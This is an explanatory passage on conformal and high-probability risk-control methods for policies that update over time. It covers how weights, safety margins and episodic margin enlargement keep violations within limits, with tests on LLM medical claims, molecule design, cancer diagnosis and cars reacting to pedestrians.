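Prinster and colleagues first tested a related calibration rule, without changing any policy, on medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The rule removed claims whose confidence scores fell below a threshold, to limit the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share by removing true claims and leaving a false one, so the usual conformal guarantee does not apply. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below every target tested. The rule also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

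The tests of policy control itself involved search problems. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its training data while trying to avoid an artificially defined forbidden region. On data about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, it kept forbidden choices within a 20% limit. Its predictions improved and were sometimes better than those of a learner with no limit.

Another test imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and some of these broke the rules of the simulated problem. Without policy control, the share of invalid proposals soon rose above 80%. Policy control kept this share within the chosen limits. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

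The last test ran a standard search method, with and without policy control, in a two-dimensional space with forbidden areas. Without policy control, the method exceeded a 40% limit on violations at three settings of how randomly it explored. With policy control, violations stayed well below the limit, and the search found solutions that were about as good or better.

These results show that policy control can reduce violations without making the search worse. But a violation in these tests meant a wasted trial, and the limits were 20% or more in the two tests with a fixed limit. The tests provide little evidence about limits of 1% or less, where the calibration depends on very few harmful cases.

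### Averages, approximate weights and new situations

As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and situations. Prinster and colleagues contrast their method with Seldonian algorithms, which return a solution only if the data show with high confidence that it meets the constraints. These algorithms give a stronger guarantee, but they cannot make an existing unsafe policy safer by mixing it with a safe one.

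The weights become harder to compute once the agent has changed its policy several times. Each policy then depends on the data that earlier ones produced, and the exact weights require the probability of every order the cases could have occurred in. Twenty cases have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past cases as independent draws from a mixture of the old policies, and estimate the largest weight from a sample of proposed actions. The theorem applies only to the exact weights. If the sample misses an action that has become much more likely, the imaginary harm also gets too little weight.

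The method also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, but the world may change, or the agent's own actions may affect what it meets next. If deleting files leads staff to store documents in unfamiliar places, the agent will face situations that its old records do not contain. Designers could treat a whole task as one action, but the probability ratios of its steps then multiply. If each of 20 steps can become 1.5 times as likely, the whole sequence can become about 3,300 times as likely, and a 1% limit would require more than 300,000 old tasks.

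### High-probability control over many rounds

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, address the averaging and the amount of computation the weights require. To approximate the weights, they make a table with a row for each round's policy and a column for each case. Each entry is the probability the policy gave to the action in that case. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The last row gives the weights for the new policy.

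The Sinkhorn algorithm is fast but not exact. Suppose the old policy handled one file and the new policy handled another, and one file was archived and the other deleted. The exact probability that the new policy deleted its file is 99%, but the algorithm gives 91%. Guo and colleagues report that the error was small in their own tests.

To replace the average guarantee, they add a safety margin to the estimated risk of each candidate policy.

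1. They calculate how much each case contributes to the possible error in each candidate's estimate.
2. They multiply these contributions by random numbers from a normal distribution and add them up, using the same random numbers for every candidate.
3. They record the largest total for any candidate, and repeat this many times.
4. They choose a margin that the largest total exceeds in only a share δ of the repetitions, and permit only candidates whose estimate plus the margin is within ε.

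The margin allows for the worst underestimate among all the candidates, so the agent may pick any candidate that passes. If none passes, it returns to a policy known to be safe. As the data grow, the probability of choosing a policy whose risk exceeds ε falls to δ or less.

With limited data, the margin can be too small. Suppose there is one candidate and 1,000 equally weighted cases, with no harm in any of them. With δ at 1%, the method puts the upper bound on the risk at about 0.33%, but the exact bound is 0.46%. The proof also assumes a finite list of candidates, situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and policies that give every action at least a minimum probability.

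Guo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with repeated policy changes.

| Task | Risk being limited | ε | δ | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Share of cancers missed | 4% | 10% | 500 |
| Stock investment | Chance of choosing the worst option | 10% | 10% | 500 |
| Safety questions | Error rate among answered questions | 10% | 20% | 200 |

Their high-probability method had the lowest risk on all three and met the limits as often as required. In the cancer task, a version with the new weights but only an average guarantee stayed within the limit from the start, while older methods needed more data to do so. The safety questions tested policy-induced shift less directly because the researchers fixed the sequence of language models in advance, so earlier answers did not affect later models.

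They also repeated the medical-claims test on 1,000 random splits, with δ at 20%. The earlier calibration rule limited false claims on average but exceeded the limit on too many individual splits. The new method and Learn Then Test, another method with a high-probability guarantee, both stayed within the limit on enough splits, but Learn Then Test was much more cautious.

### Enlarging the margin before each update

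Neither method covers people who change their behaviour in response to the agent's policy. A car needs a wide safety margin if pedestrians are unpredictable, but the margin affects how the car drives, which affects how the pedestrians behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the policy in episodes. In each episode, the car drives many times under one policy, and the designers measure the prediction errors. Before changing the policy, they widen the margin by the most that the change could add to those errors.

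Let r be the current margin and q the margin that the latest data support. Suppose that changing the margin by one metre can change the prediction errors by at most κ metres. The next margin r′ must then satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If the data support a smaller margin and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With a current margin of 2 metres, a q of 0.8 metres and a κ of 0.25, the next margin is 1.04 metres. Going straight to 0.8 metres would not allow for the pedestrians' reaction. If the data support a margin larger than the current one, the next margin is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which is larger than q. The margins are certain to converge, apart from sampling error, if κ is below one third.

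The designers can choose how confident to be that each new policy meets the limit. For 95% confidence and a 1% limit, the formula for q requires about 15,000 drives per episode. The stricter conformal rule described earlier needs only 299 cases, so a better formula could considerably reduce the number of drives.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and gave the car a prediction model that ignored this reaction. With a 10% limit and 1,000 drives per episode, the margin shrank to about 0.78 and kept its 90% coverage throughout. When they recalibrated after each episode without accounting for the next policy change, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and then recovered.

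In a simulation with six quadcopters, the margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the controlled quadcopter's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. There were no collisions, but there were none under the simpler rules either, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions. This test shows that the method can reduce an overly cautious margin, but not that it prevents more collisions. The researchers also set κ to 0.6, so their proof did not guarantee that the margins would settle.

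The same problem can arise without any people. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that must keep its position at or above zero. Its model predicts that a positive command will raise the position, but the command actually lowers it. The old policy always gives a negative command, so the machine stays safe. The designers measure the model's errors under this policy and build the resulting margin into a new controller. The new controller gives positive commands as a precaution, and these drive the machine out of the safe region from every starting point.

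To correct for this, they again enlarge the margin by a bound on how much the policy change can increase the model's errors. The bound can become very large for long journeys because small differences can grow over time. A difference that doubles every second is about 1,000 times as large after ten seconds. Designers can estimate the bound from data instead, but must then allow for the chance that the estimate is too low.

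### What designers need to know about the environment

The approaches require different kinds of knowledge.

| Approach | What designers must know | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal policy control | Each policy's action probabilities and one policy with acceptable risk | The mix of situations and the risk of each action in them |
| High-probability version | The same, with a finite list of candidate policies | The same |
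| Episodes with enlarged margins | A bound on how much a policy change can increase the errors | Everything except the reaction to the policy |

The episodic method for cars also needs a starting margin that is already safe. Designers can often choose a very wide one, as long as the car can still find a path.

Suppose a company makes its chatbot more willing to answer, and this attracts users with more dangerous requests. Conformal policy control can correct for the chatbot's new answers to the old requests, but not for the new requests. To use the episodic approach, the company would need a limit on how strongly users could respond to an update. It might estimate that limit from earlier updates, but they could not show that users would stay within it after the next one.
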